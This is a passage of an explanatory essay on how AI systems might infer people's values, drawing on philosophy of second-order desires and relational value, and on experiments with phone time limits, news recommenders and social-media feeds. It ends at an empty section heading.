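In weak evaluation, a person ranks options by how attractive they are. A hungry person might put off lunch until after a swim to enjoy both. In strong evaluation, a person judges the desires themselves as higher or lower, noble or base, according to the kind of life they belong to. Someone tempted to run away may stay because running away would be cowardly and they want to be courageous.

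The two kinds of evaluation also involve different kinds of conflict. Lunch and swimming conflict only because of the timetable, and on another day a person could have both at noon. Courage and cowardice conflict by definition. Part of being courageous is resisting the impulse to run, so no change of circumstances would let someone give in to it and still be courageous.

Taylor applies this to a man who can't stop overeating. The man may see his struggle as one between dignity and degradation. A friend may persuade him to see it instead as a question of cholesterol, weight and the pleasures he will miss if his health fails. He tries to give up cream cake either way, but Taylor thinks his motive has changed.

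Ana's complaint about her evenings could also be of either kind. Suppose she had an extra hour each night, so that scrolling no longer took time from sleep or reading. That would resolve her complaint if she was worried about tiredness and unread books, but not if she was worried about becoming someone who can't sit quietly with a page. She ranks reading above scrolling either way, so to tell which worry she has, an observer would need to hear her explain what she thinks is wrong with scrolling.

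A sceptic may suspect that talk of dignity disguises something else. Taylor considers the possibility that the overeater's shame is really a childhood fear of losing his parents' love, in which case the real issue was cholesterol. He doesn't claim to refute this, but he suggests that hard-headed critics often admire a life of clear-eyed calculation as higher than one of comfortable illusion, which is also a strong evaluation.

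Taylor also denies that people create their values by choosing them. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man torn between staying with his ailing mother and joining the French Resistance, and concluded that only a choice could settle the matter. Taylor replies that the young man is torn because he already feels that both claims on him matter. If choosing gave the claims their force, he could end his dilemma by declaring one of them void.

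Taylor sees a strong evaluation as an attempt to put into words a sense of what matters, often in terms borrowed from other people. The attempt can fail, and it can also change the sense it describes. For example, the overeater's shame fades once he thinks in terms of cholesterol. Ana's first answer to a question about her values may therefore be poor, and finding a better one may slightly change the value.

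### Desires to desire, identities and policies

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis defines a value as something that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He then has to say which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and what valuing is. He takes valuing something to be a second-order desire, the desire to desire it.

Smith (1989) explains why philosophers find theories of this type attractive. If valuing is a kind of desire, then believing that an act is right is connected with wanting to do it. The connection is loose in Lewis's theory, because Ana can value reading even on nights when she has no desire to read, as long as she wishes she wanted to. Frankfurt's second-order volition requires more, because a person can't want a desire to move them unless they already have it.

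Frankfurt's doctor, who desires to desire the drug but doesn't value it, looks like a counterexample to Lewis. A defender of Lewis can answer that the doctor wants the craving only to help his patients, and that valuing requires wanting a desire for its own sake. On this view, an observer would have to ask why Ana wishes she enjoyed novels. If she wishes it only to impress a colleague, she doesn't value reading them.

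The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that a person's reasons come from their *practical identity*, a description under which they value themselves and find their life worth living. Such a description might be "mother", "doctor" or "member of this church", and each gives a person reasons to do some things and never to do others. To find out whether "reader" is part of Ana's practical identity, an observer would ask whether, if she never opened a book again, she would miss reading as one misses a hobby or feel that she was no longer quite herself.

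McDonald objects that Korsgaard's approach does not adequately allow for people to be responsible for immoral or imprudent acts. If an action is fully Ana's own only when it fits an identity she values, it is hard to see how the scrolling can be her own doing, yet she blames herself for it. McDonald proposes that Kantians instead adopt something like Frankfurt's view of responsibility. Korsgaard later answered that an action can be a person's own to varying degrees, so a bad action is defective but still an action.

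According to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), Michael Bratman develops both Frankfurt's idea and Watson's. He treats valuing as a kind of policy, so to value reading is to have a standing policy of treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. Ana might also have a policy of giving no weight, after eleven o'clock, to the thought that the next video could be funny. She can break this policy without giving it up, as people do with diets.

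Bratman's answer to the regress is that a policy has authority because it gives a person's life continuity, connecting what Ana decides tonight with what she planned last month and expects to do next year. It doesn't need approval from a higher policy, provided that it doesn't conflict with her other policies. An observer would have to follow her deliberations for some time, not just interview her once, to see what she counts as a reason and whether she plans around it, for example by leaving her phone to charge in the kitchen. The account is less convincing about policies that have outlived their purpose, because someone may keep treating a thing as a reason out of stubbornness, long after they have stopped caring about it.

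These accounts can differ on what the same person values. Suppose Ana wishes she still loved novels as she did at twenty. She makes no plans to read, would feel no less herself without books, and thinks on balance that videos are a sensible way to rest after work. Lewis would count reading among her values, but Watson, Korsgaard and Bratman would not. A system that asked her only "Do you wish you wanted to read more?" would implicitly adopt Lewis's account.

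### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Most of these philosophers would trust a person's considered judgement over an impulse that conflicts with it. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly uses Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn* to show that the impulse can be the better of the two.

Huck is a white boy helping Jim, an enslaved man, escape down the Mississippi. He believes he is stealing from Jim's owner. After thinking it over, he decides to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe to do it. But when two men hunting for runaways question him, he finds he can't, and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he thinks of himself as weak and wicked.

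Arpaly argues that Huck does not do the right thing by accident. On the raft he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and this stops him from turning Jim in, although he has no principle that expresses this. He therefore acts for a good reason without knowing that it is one, and he deserves credit.

Frankfurt and Watson could accept that Huck Finn acted better than his values, which included obedience to the laws he grew up with. They set out to explain which motives are a person's own, and a person's own values may be terrible. This reply is consistent, but it should worry anyone who wants AI to serve people's reflective values. An assistant that asked Huck what he stood for on reflection, and then helped him live up to it, would have helped him send Jim back to slavery.

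Watson might instead say that Huck's conscience is mere upbringing, like the aversion to divorce. This doesn't fit the story well, since Huck not only feels guilty but also thinks about what he ought to do and reaches a conclusion. Taylor's account fits better. Huck has a sense of what matters that includes Jim, but he can't express it in the moral vocabulary he was taught. With a better vocabulary, he might endorse what he did.

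Suppose Ana similarly decides, after calm thought, that she owes her brother nothing until he apologises, but the next day finds herself ringing to ask how he is. If Arpaly is right, an observer has reason to take the call as seriously as the decision. But someone then has to judge which better reflects what Ana cares about.

### Whose idea of the true self?

Experiments on the "true self" suggest that people's own morals influence their judgements about which values truly belong to someone else. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) ran the original studies, with 130 and 201 participants. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both with 803 Americans.

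In the first study, participants read 12 short stories about people whose behaviour had changed. Each participant saw four changes for the better, four for the worse and four neutral ones, such as switching to a different type of computer. They decided whether each change came from the person's true self, meaning the deepest part of their being, from a surface self that the person had picked up from society, or from neither. Half the participants read each moral story with the change reversed, so the researchers could compare opposite changes in the same behaviour.

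In the replication, 65% of participants attributed the change in the story about alcoholism to the true self when it was for the better, and 35% did when it was for the worse. On average, participants attributed 2.7 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.1 of the four bad ones and 1.5 of the four neutral ones. But a story about a romantic partner showed no clear difference, and one about a boss showed the reverse, with 44% choosing the true self for the good change and 59% for the bad one. The overall effect was about half as large as in the original study.

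The second study used changes that liberals and conservatives might judge differently. Some people in the stories became religious or patriotic, for instance, while others gave up sexist views or began to support the environment. Participants rated, on a nine-point scale, how far something deep within the person had always been calling them to change. The replication had 414 liberals and 218 conservatives, who gave these average ratings:

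| Direction of the change | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Towards liberal values | 6.11 | 5.57 |
| Towards conservative values | 4.89 | 6.63 |

Each group was more likely to see a true self emerging when the person moved towards the group's own values. This effect was much larger than in the original study. But the political labels are rough. One "liberal" change was from greed to generosity, which few conservatives would oppose. This may be why the two groups differ less in the first row.

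*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reviews similar findings about other judgements. Observers' views about what a person values, and about whether the person has shown weakness of will, also seem to depend on whether they approve of the behaviour. Two people who know the same facts about Ana could therefore disagree about whether her scrolling is a lapse, because one of them disapproves of phone use.

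In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, some contributors suggested that the idea of a good true self protects people's reputations or flatters them. A reply pointed out that people judge others just as generously. The stories in these experiments were about strangers whom participants had to imagine as different from themselves in almost every way.

The experiments tested what observers believe about people in very short stories, with little information about what those people thought of their own desires. They therefore don't establish that "true self" is only a label people give to behaviour they like. Frankfurt and Watson define a person's values by that person's own attitudes, so an observer can be wrong about those values. A reader who insists that Frankfurt's willing addict must want to quit deep down is probably making the mistake these experiments would predict.

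The findings are still a warning to anyone who has to guess another person's values, including the contractors who rate a chatbot's answers and the engineers who decide what counts as a lapse. An engineer who classifies Ana's reading as her real value and her scrolling as a weakness may only be expressing his own opinion of phones. He needs evidence that would have led him to the opposite conclusion if she had approved of scrolling. Ana is the obvious source, to the extent that she can report her own attitudes accurately.

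The philosophers disagree about whether that attitude is a desire, a judgement, an identity or a policy. For Watson and Taylor, it needn't begin as an attitude towards a desire, since Ana may first decide how to spend her evening or what sort of life to lead. But in each account she can endorse or reject a want she already has, so people who behave identically can have opposite values. Ana thinks of her nights of scrolling as lapses, while another woman with the same record might love hers and resent the nights she spends reading.

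## What makes a value relational?

A *relational value* is something a person values as part of a relationship with particular people, or something that exists only because of the relationships between people. For example, what Ana owes her brother depends partly on him and on their history, so she can't decide it alone in the way she can decide whether she endorses her nights of scrolling.

Environmental researchers popularised the term "relational values". People assessing a forest's worth used to choose between instrumental value, such as timber and clean water, and intrinsic value, which the forest has whether or not anyone benefits. In *Why Protect Nature?* (2016), Kai Chan, Patricia Balvanera and colleagues argued that many people care about nature for reasons that fit neither category. A family might look after a wood because their grandparents planted it, and refuse to exchange it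 for a finer one. Chan and colleagues defined relational values as the preferences, principles and virtues associated with relationships.

Three philosophical claims go under the name "relational value". The first is that people value particular individuals and relationships that nothing else can replace. The second is that some goods depend on who provides them and why. The third is that people learn how to regard themselves from how others treat them. Someone could accept any one of these claims without the other two.

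### People without substitutes

Something is *fungible* if a similar thing can replace it without loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) gives the example of money, since nobody minds getting two five-dollar bills for a ten. Suppose Ana meets a man who tells her brother's kind of jokes, likes the same music and has never been rude to her. If she loved her brother only for his qualities, she would have a reason to "trade up".

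Niko Kolodny's *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) offers an explanation of why she has no such reason. In his view, Ana's reason for loving her brother is that he is her brother. As Wong (2025) describes Kolodny's view in *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love*, a friendship or romance justifies love only if it includes a lasting pattern of mutual concern, but a family tie can justify love without one. Love can therefore outlast the qualities that first attracted someone, though it doesn't have to survive everything. Kolodny imagines a reputable historian who devotes himself to denying the Holocaust. The historian cares for his wife as much as ever, but she can no longer respect him as an equal, and Kolodny thinks she would be justified in ceasing to love him.

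Brewer-Davis's *Partiality and the Significance of Shared History* recounts a comparison of two travellers from Kolodny's later work. One gets help from many strangers, owes each of them thanks, and moves on once he has repaid them. The other gets exactly the same help from a single companion, and now has an open-ended reason to care how that companion fares. Brewer-Davis complains that Kolodny never explains why one long history should matter more than the sum of its parts. Her own explanation is that people who deal with each other for years shape each other's minds, which a string of strangers doesn't do.

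In *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means treating the other person's needs, interests and desires as giving you reasons you would otherwise lack. Lovett and Riedener (2025) give an example in *Touching the Good*. Your neighbour Rachel crashes her car, and her partner Lynn has to manage the children, the house and the business alone. Thousands of people are as overstretched as Lynn, but you have a reason to help her that you don't have for helping the others.

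Kreft (2022), in *Irreplaceability and the Desire-Account of Love*, doubts that valuing a relationship fully explains why a loved one is irreplaceable. She imagines parents who are offered another child, Eva, in exchange for their small daughter, Ada. Eva has everything they value in Ada and also sleeps better, and Ada would flourish in her new family. Loving parents would refuse. But if they value having a relationship of this type, Kreft asks, why wouldn't a second child make up for the loss of the first? The new relationship would be just as valuable, yet nobody expects the parents' grief to shrink accordingly. She adds that parents who agreed to the exchange in a moment of confusion would later feel guilty *towards Ada*, even if she had come to no harm.

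Kolodny could answer that the parents value their history with Ada, which a history with Eva can't replace. Kreft objects that he also needs to say which histories justify love, and he does so by sorting them into valuable types, such as friendships and families. She proposes instead that love is a desire for a person, specifically for an open-ended "deep conversation" with them. With a baby, that might mean throwing her in the air and catching her.

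Both sides of this dispute accept that Ana's brother is irreplaceable, but they disagree about why. His irreplaceability is a problem for methods that predict what people want from the features of their options. A recommender can find Ana another video like the one she enjoyed, but someone similar to her brother couldn't replace him. This is less of a problem for preferentists. If Kreft is right that love is itself a desire, a preferentist can say that Ana wants her brother in particular.

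### Who provides it, and why

Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in several ways. They use some things, and they respect, admire or love others. What kind of good something is depends on how it makes sense to value it. Gifts between friends express the friendship and keep it going, while a purchase leaves buyer and seller free to walk away. If Ana's brother cooks her dinner and she leaves enough cash to cover the ingredients and his time, he has every right to be hurt, because she has treated his gift as a purchase.

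Philip Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) locates the difference in what people would do if circumstances changed. Suppose two colleagues each helped Ana on the same twelve occasions last year. One did it because helping happened to suit him, but the other would have helped even if it had been inconvenient. Only the second is her friend. Pettit thinks respect works the same way. He often uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband lets her do almost anything she likes. She still isn't free, because she depends on his continued willingness to let her.

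An observer therefore can't tell whether Ana has a friend by counting favours. Knowing what each person gave up to do a favour would help, but friendship also depends on what they would have done in situations that never arose.

In some friendships, people want a reliable friend because reliable help is useful. Kapur (1991), in *Why It Is Wrong to Be Always Guided by the Best*, distinguishes friendships that people value chiefly for their usefulness from those they value chiefly for their own sake. A dependable paid helper would do as well for Ana if her friendship is of the first kind, but if she would still miss her friend with the helper in place, she valued more than usefulness.

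Goods of this kind can exist between strangers too. Vandieken (2022) quotes T. M. Scanlon's view that people have reason to seek a relation of "mutual recognition" with everyone, and that this relation, though much less personal than friendship, is also worth having for its own sake. If this is why someone refuses to cheat a stranger, they care about living on terms that both of them could accept.

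### A self that others help to form

The philosophers of self-relation mostly asked what stance a person takes towards their own wants. Axel Honneth asked what a person needs from others to be able to take a confident stance at all. In *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992), he argues that people build and maintain a positive relation to themselves only by experiencing recognition. Ikäheimo (2022), in *Recognition and the Human Life-Form*, sets out its three forms:

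| What others give | What the person gains | Where modern societies expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Love | Self-confidence, or basic trust in one's own needs and views | Family and close relationships |
| Respect | Self-respect, as someone with the same rights as anyone else | Law |
| Esteem | Self-esteem, from contributing something others value | Work |

Honneth's account of love starts with infancy. At first, a baby treats its mother as something that exists to meet its needs. It gradually has to accept that she is a separate person, and finds that she still loves it. A child who learns this can be alone without terror, and can later voice a need or disagree with someone without expecting them to leave.

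If this is right, reflective values depend on relational conditions. Watson thought a person's values were what they would put forward in a calm and honest moment. But if Ana's family laughed at her opinions throughout her childhood, she may not trust any opinion she reaches in such a moment, and asking her more carefully wouldn't solve that.

Ikäheimo points out that Honneth's standard is still individualistic, since he judges a society by whether it gives individuals what they need to realise themselves. Honneth hoped every culture could accept this standard. Many critics reply that self-realisation is an ideal of modern Europe, and Honneth has wavered on the question.

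Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, who interpret Confucian ethics as an ethics of roles, go much further. In their reading, a person has no self underneath her roles. Ana lives her roles as sister, daughter and colleague instead of playing them. In the *Analects*, good conduct towards parents and elder brothers is the root of humaneness. For a role ethicist, it makes little sense to ask what Ana wants from the quarrel apart from being a sister, because she has no separate self that could want anything.

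In *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007), Thaddeus Metz bases a theory of right action on the southern African saying that a person is a person through other persons. He argues that acts are right insofar as they promote harmony, which has two parts. People *identify* with each other when they share a way of life and think of themselves as "we", and they show *solidarity* when each cares about the other's quality of life for the other's sake. If Ana pays her brother's rent but avoids seeing him, she shows solidarity without identifying with him. The reverse is true if they spend every Sunday together but neither would lend the other money.

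Feminist philosophers have applied similar ideas to self-government. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, collects several accounts that share the idea that people need skills and self-trust to run their own lives, and that relationships can build or damage both. Marilyn Friedman, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies this to love. She compares love to a federation, in which two people act together for many purposes but remain separate agents. Some other philosophers describe love as a merger in which two people pool their interests, and critics object that the lovers would lose their independence. On Friedman's view, each may even become more autonomous, for example by learning from the other to judge themselves realistically.

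These claims need different kinds of support. Psychologists can investigate whether children who lack dependable care grow up less confident in their own judgement. It is much harder to see what evidence could show that a person consists of their roles. But the developmental claim, if true, is enough reason for someone designing an assistant for Ana to care how its replies affect her confidence.

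### Sympathy and commitment

Economists have long represented concern for others by including other people's welfare in a person's utility. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen argued that this covers only part of how people relate to one another. He used *sympathy* for concern that affects one's own welfare, as when hearing about torture makes someone feel ill, and *commitment* for a readiness to act that doesn't depend on feeling better for it. For example, someone may not feel worse off because of the torture but still think it wrong and be prepared to make sacrifices to stop it.

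Suppose Ana's brother is in hospital. The long journey and the awkwardness between them would reduce Ana's welfare by 4 units, and her visit would increase his by 6. If her sympathy makes each unit he gains worth half a unit to her, she gains 3 units and loses 4. She visits him even though she would be 1 unit better off at home.

To explain Ana's visit by sympathy alone, an economist has to conclude that she cares more than that, and that each unit of his welfare is worth at least two-thirds of a unit to her. Because this estimate assumes she only wants him to be better off, it wrongly predicts that she would be happiest if someone else cheered him up just as much and spared her the journey. An assistant that trusted the estimate might offer to book a visitor, even though Ana may well feel that *she* ought to go.

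Philosophers call a reason like Ana's *agent-relative*, because it refers to the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* explains that obligations to particular people often feature in arguments against consequentialism, the view that people should do whatever has the best results overall. If Ana could get two other people to visit their brothers by neglecting her own, the overall result might be better, but she would still have a reason to visit him. A utility function can represent this if it is Ana's and gives a low score to histories in which *she* neglects him. Her brother would need a different function, so an assistant serving both can't simply maximise hers.

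Sen also tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy is indignant, and the second asks which he would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," says the first. The second replies that the first boy has nothing to complain about, because he got the smaller one. Sen observes that this is a good answer if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy. If he would have chosen it out of commitment to a norm of politeness, he can get the same apple and still have a complaint.

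### The condolence letter

Suppose Ana receives a letter of condolence from an old friend after the death of an aunt she loved. In one version the friend wrote the letter, and in the other the friend typed one line into a chatbot and sent the result unread. By coincidence, the wording is identical.

All three kinds of relational value give Ana a reason to prefer the first version. She wanted to hear from this friend, and an equally well-phrased letter from a kind stranger wouldn't have been the same. The friend's effort is part of what the letter gives her. And by spending an evening finding words for Ana's grief, the friend shows her that it matters, which may help her take it seriously herself.

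A utility function can represent this preference, provided that it scores whole histories. Let U(h) be the utility to Ana of a history h, which includes the words, who chose them and why. Say that U is 5 if the friend wrote the letter and 1 if the machine did. By the noisy-choice formula with β at 1, she would choose the friend's letter with probability

exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(1)) = 98%

Now suppose a rater who sees only the words compares the two letters. The reward model gives each text x a score r(x). The texts are the same, so their scores are too, and the model predicts a 50% chance that the rater picks the friend's letter. More ratings will not change this prediction.

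The problem is worse when the texts differ. Real condolence letters are often clumsy. If the friend's own letter rambles, Ana might value it at 4 and would choose it over the machine's graceful one 95% of the time. A rater who sees only the texts will probably pick the graceful one. Training on such ratings would then reward the outcome Ana likes less.

One remedy is to tell raters who wrote each letter. That restores the missing information, so the problem lies in what raters see, not in comparison itself. But it doesn't help much in training a chatbot, because the chatbot writes every letter the raters compare. It would be more useful to compare a reply that drafts the whole letter with one that asks the friend what they remember about the aunt. To choose between those replies, a rater would have to think about what Ana will eventually receive.

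If Ana never finds out which version she got, someone who thinks that only experiences matter to welfare will say she has lost nothing. But most preferentists allow preferences about how things are as well as about how they feel. Ana can want her friend to have written the letter, just as she can want her partner to be faithful, and not merely want to believe these things.

Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) argue in *Alignment Is Not Enough* that preference optimisation can't represent relational ethics at all, "because relational obligations are not preferences". They define a preference as something a user would choose if asked, and use "relational obligation" for something a system produces through its design, often without anyone choosing it.

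Pasandi and Pasandi are thinking mainly of companion chatbots. In February 2023, the company behind one of these, Replika, removed the chatbot's romantic features without warning after an order from Italy's data protection authority. Many users grieved as if a relationship had ended. On the users' forum, the share of posts related to mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. Pasandi and Pasandi point out that the attachment had built up over months of conversation, so rating one reply against another would not have revealed it.

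Pasandi and Pasandi are right that obligations aren't preferences, but this isn't specific to relationships. Ana's obligation to repay a bank doesn't depend on whether she feels like it either. Their conclusion that preferences can't represent relational ethics at all is too strong. A utility function over histories can rank a company that warns its users above one that doesn't. Many of those users would presumably have chosen a warning if asked, which makes it a preference by their own definition. Chan and colleagues even list preferences among relational values.

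Their point about single replies is much better, and the condolence letter supports it. Raters could in principle compare two year-long records of conversations with a companion, but reading them would take a very long time, and the raters would not have lived through either year.

Another, better argument supports something close to their conclusion. A utility function can give low scores to the histories in which Ana neglects her brother, but only after someone has worked out what she owes him. Asking her what she would choose might not settle that, since she could choose wrongly.

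A function that scores histories also captures only part of the answer. Suppose it gives equal scores to a history in which Kreft's parents keep Ada and one in which they lose her and later have another child. That would mean they have no reason to choose one history over the other, but not that they should stop grieving. Similarly, a lower score for a history in which Ana neglects her brother doesn't show that she should apologise to him in particular. Anyone who wants an assistant to help people with their relationships will need to represent things like reasons to grieve and who is owed an apology separately.

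### When a tie is oppressive

The most serious objection to relational values is that relationships can be oppressive and that people adapt to them. In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), Thomas Hill described a deferential wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She isn't afraid of him. She believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and she is glad to do it well. Her husband is irreplaceable to her, and her sense of her own worth comes from being his wife. An assistant that served her relational values as they are would help her continue to defer to him.

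Theorists of special relationships can answer part of the objection. In *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, Abizadeh and Gilabert (2006) accept that some relationships are valuable for their own sake but argue that none is valuable unconditionally. Whether a relationship creates special responsibilities depends on whether it respects moral constraints. Kolodny similarly holds that a history of abuse gives the victim reason for resentment and the abuser reason to make amends, but gives neither of them a reason for loyalty.

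Relationships that mix kindness and harm are harder cases. Brewer-Davis imagines two pirates who rob merchant ships together. One nursed the other through scurvy and received a hand-carved peg leg from him. She argues that Kolodny has no principle for deciding what such people owe each other. Most families also mix kindness and harm, and Ana's may be one of them.

These answers also leave out the person who sees nothing wrong. Theorists of relational autonomy reply that their view was designed for this problem. Because relationships can damage the capacities that people need to govern themselves, we should examine the conditions in which someone came to hold a value before treating it as authoritative. They disagree about what to look for:

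- Friedman asks whether a person has reflected on her commitments without coercion or manipulation. She doesn't require any particular conclusion, so some deferential wives would count as autonomous.
- Andrea Westlund asks whether the person is prepared to answer for her commitments when others question them. A wife who can only refer the questioner to her husband would fail, but one who can defend her way of life in her own words might pass.
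- Marina Oshana asks whether the person actually has power over her own life, including enough security to refuse or leave. A wife with no money of her own could fail this test however well she argues.

The stricter tests protect more people from oppressive relationships but also overrule more people who know what they are doing. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warns against assuming that women who accept unfair terms have lost the ability to choose. Many are doing the best they can with few options. Her warning is a reason to give people better options and ask again, which is less insulting than declaring that their values don't count.

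The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks the objection is a reason to return to behavioural or reflective values, because the deferential wife's choices and her considered endorsement show the same deference. *Constructive Alignment* makes the related argument that if alignment means satisfying the preferences people express, it can't distinguish AI systems that respect human agency from those that shape what people come to want.

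But the reply doesn't give an assistant a test it could apply to a single message. Suppose Ana writes that she ought to apologise to her brother because she always does. She may be generous, or he may have taught her over twenty years that every quarrel is her fault. Westlund would want to know how she answers when someone asks what she did wrong, and Oshana what happens in the family when she doesn't apologise.

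## Do people endorse what they choose?

Most people may endorse what they choose. To find out, researchers have to learn both what a person does and what that person wants after thinking about it. Many studies instead measure how people feel afterwards, which doesn't show whether they endorse the choice. Someone can endorse a choice that made them miserable, such as sitting up all night with a sick child, and regret one they enjoyed.

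### Paying for a lock

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes an experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram adverts in 2020. Participants installed an app that timed their phone use. The economists focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting.

A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits on other apps. When an app reached its limit, the phone blocked it, and in most cases the owner couldn't lift the block until the next day. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% set limits that actually restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks of the experiment. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16%) on the six target apps than people without the feature. On average, participants would give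 up $4.20 to have the feature for three weeks.

If Ana is happy to act on whatever she wants at the time, a lock like this is worthless to her. When she doesn't want to scroll after eleven, she can stop without it, and when she does want to, it gets in her way. She has a reason to pay for it only if she expects to have a desire tonight that she doesn't want to act on. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has a desire of that kind, so the experiment comes close to measuring second-order volitions. It is good evidence that people's behaviour differs from their reflective values.

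A defender of revealed preference can fairly point out that setting a limit is also behaviour. Allcott and colleagues give more weight to Ana's choice at nine, when she sets the lock, than to her choice at midnight, because they define a self-control problem as consuming more than one would have chosen in advance. Favouring the earlier choice is a normative assumption, as is Kleinberg and colleagues' trust in the deliberate side.

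The economists paid another randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Using less apparently makes people want less, so the desires a recommender records are partly a product of what it showed people earlier.

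Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a mathematical model and estimated that people without self-control problems would use these apps 48 minutes (31%) less a day. This is more than double the 22 minutes they observed because the model includes habits that build up over a longer time. The estimate depends on assumptions, such as a straight-line relation between the price of screen time and the amount people use.

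People vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (2026), a later brief for policymakers by the same economists, reports that about 42% of participants did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut down by more than a fifth. By their model, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An engineer who treated every long session as a lapse would therefore misjudge many people who are content with their phone use.

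The experiment had much less effect on mood. Payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers usually call an effect under 0.2 small. Limits raised the index by 0.04, too little to distinguish from no effect. The main improvement people reported was better concentration, with no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. A researcher who measured only happiness would have found no problem with the apps, even though most people who could lock them did.

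Fewer people would probably have set limits on their own, since the surveys guided participants through choosing limits that matched their ideal screen time. The participants had also volunteered for a study of phone use, early in the COVID-19 pandemic and before short videos made up most of what people saw in their feeds. When Allcott and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble American adults, the estimated effect of self-control problems grew.

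### Articles people would ideally read

A lock can reduce Ana's scrolling, but it won't change how the app chooses videos. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built a recommender based on what people ideally want. They asked 898 people how much they would "actually" want to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then trained one model to predict the "actual" answers and another to predict the "ideal" ones, both from the person's reactions to other articles.

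In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to 42 articles, and each received a recommendation from among ten others. Some got the article that the first model ranked highest for them, some got the second model's favourite, and the rest got one at random. For 2,504 people the two models disagreed. The model of actual preferences was more likely to pick a story about a paternity scandal, and the model of ideal preferences was more likely to pick tips on personal finance. These people responded as follows, with ratings on a seven-point scale:

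| | Article they would actually want | Article they would ideally want |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Thought the time well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article, so the ratings don't come only from people who had chosen it. People clicked on the ideal articles less often, and those who read them enjoyed them less but thought they had gained more. Few experiments separate people's later mood from their later approval this clearly.

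It is less clear that the word "ideally" identified what these readers value, because it encourages respectable answers. Someone who grew up believing that sensible adults read about pensions would rate the finance tips as ideal, and would then report feeling better off for the same reason, whether or not they would defend that belief. Khambatta and colleagues also tested only one article per person, whereas Ana's wish to read novels has to last for several hundred pages.

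### Which clicks a feed learns from

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

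People wanted the algorithm's choices slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political choices less, by 0.18. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm. It therefore kept people on the site longer while showing them political tweets they wanted less than the recent ones.

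This gap is real but small, and there was hardly any gap overall. Answering the question also took less reflection than choosing a limit to live with for weeks. A participant who has just said yes or no to nineteen tweets may answer for the twentieth as quickly as they would press the like button. The result shows that behaviour and stated wishes differ, but not how far those wishes express anyone's values.

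Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) later studied the same site, now called X, and asked users directly about their values. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* covers 715 American users in the autumn of 2024. The researchers used a standard psychological list of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal success, and had a language model label which of these each post expressed. They then compared each person's own ranking of the values with their ranking in different sets of posts. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

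The values expressed in posts from accounts people followed matched their own values fairly well (average correlation 0.30). But among those posts, the more likely the algorithm was to promote ones expressing a particular value, the lower the user tended to rank that value (correlation −0.15). Most of this misalignment was among Democrats. For Republicans the correlation was close to zero, and slightly positive when the study was repeated.

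Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies lead the algorithm to show people posts that conflict with their values. People tended to like or repost posts that expressed their own values. The posts they replied to did so much less, and those that Democrats replied to ran slightly against their values, presumably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up under 7% of the reactions, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. When someone replies to a post because it appalled them, the algorithm shows them more like it.

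Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on personal reactions come from only 149 people. Still, their results should change how we think about behavioural evidence, because following an account and reposting are also behaviours, and they matched people's values quite well. At least part of the problem seems to be how engineers weighted different behaviours.

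### An option that nobody can choose alone

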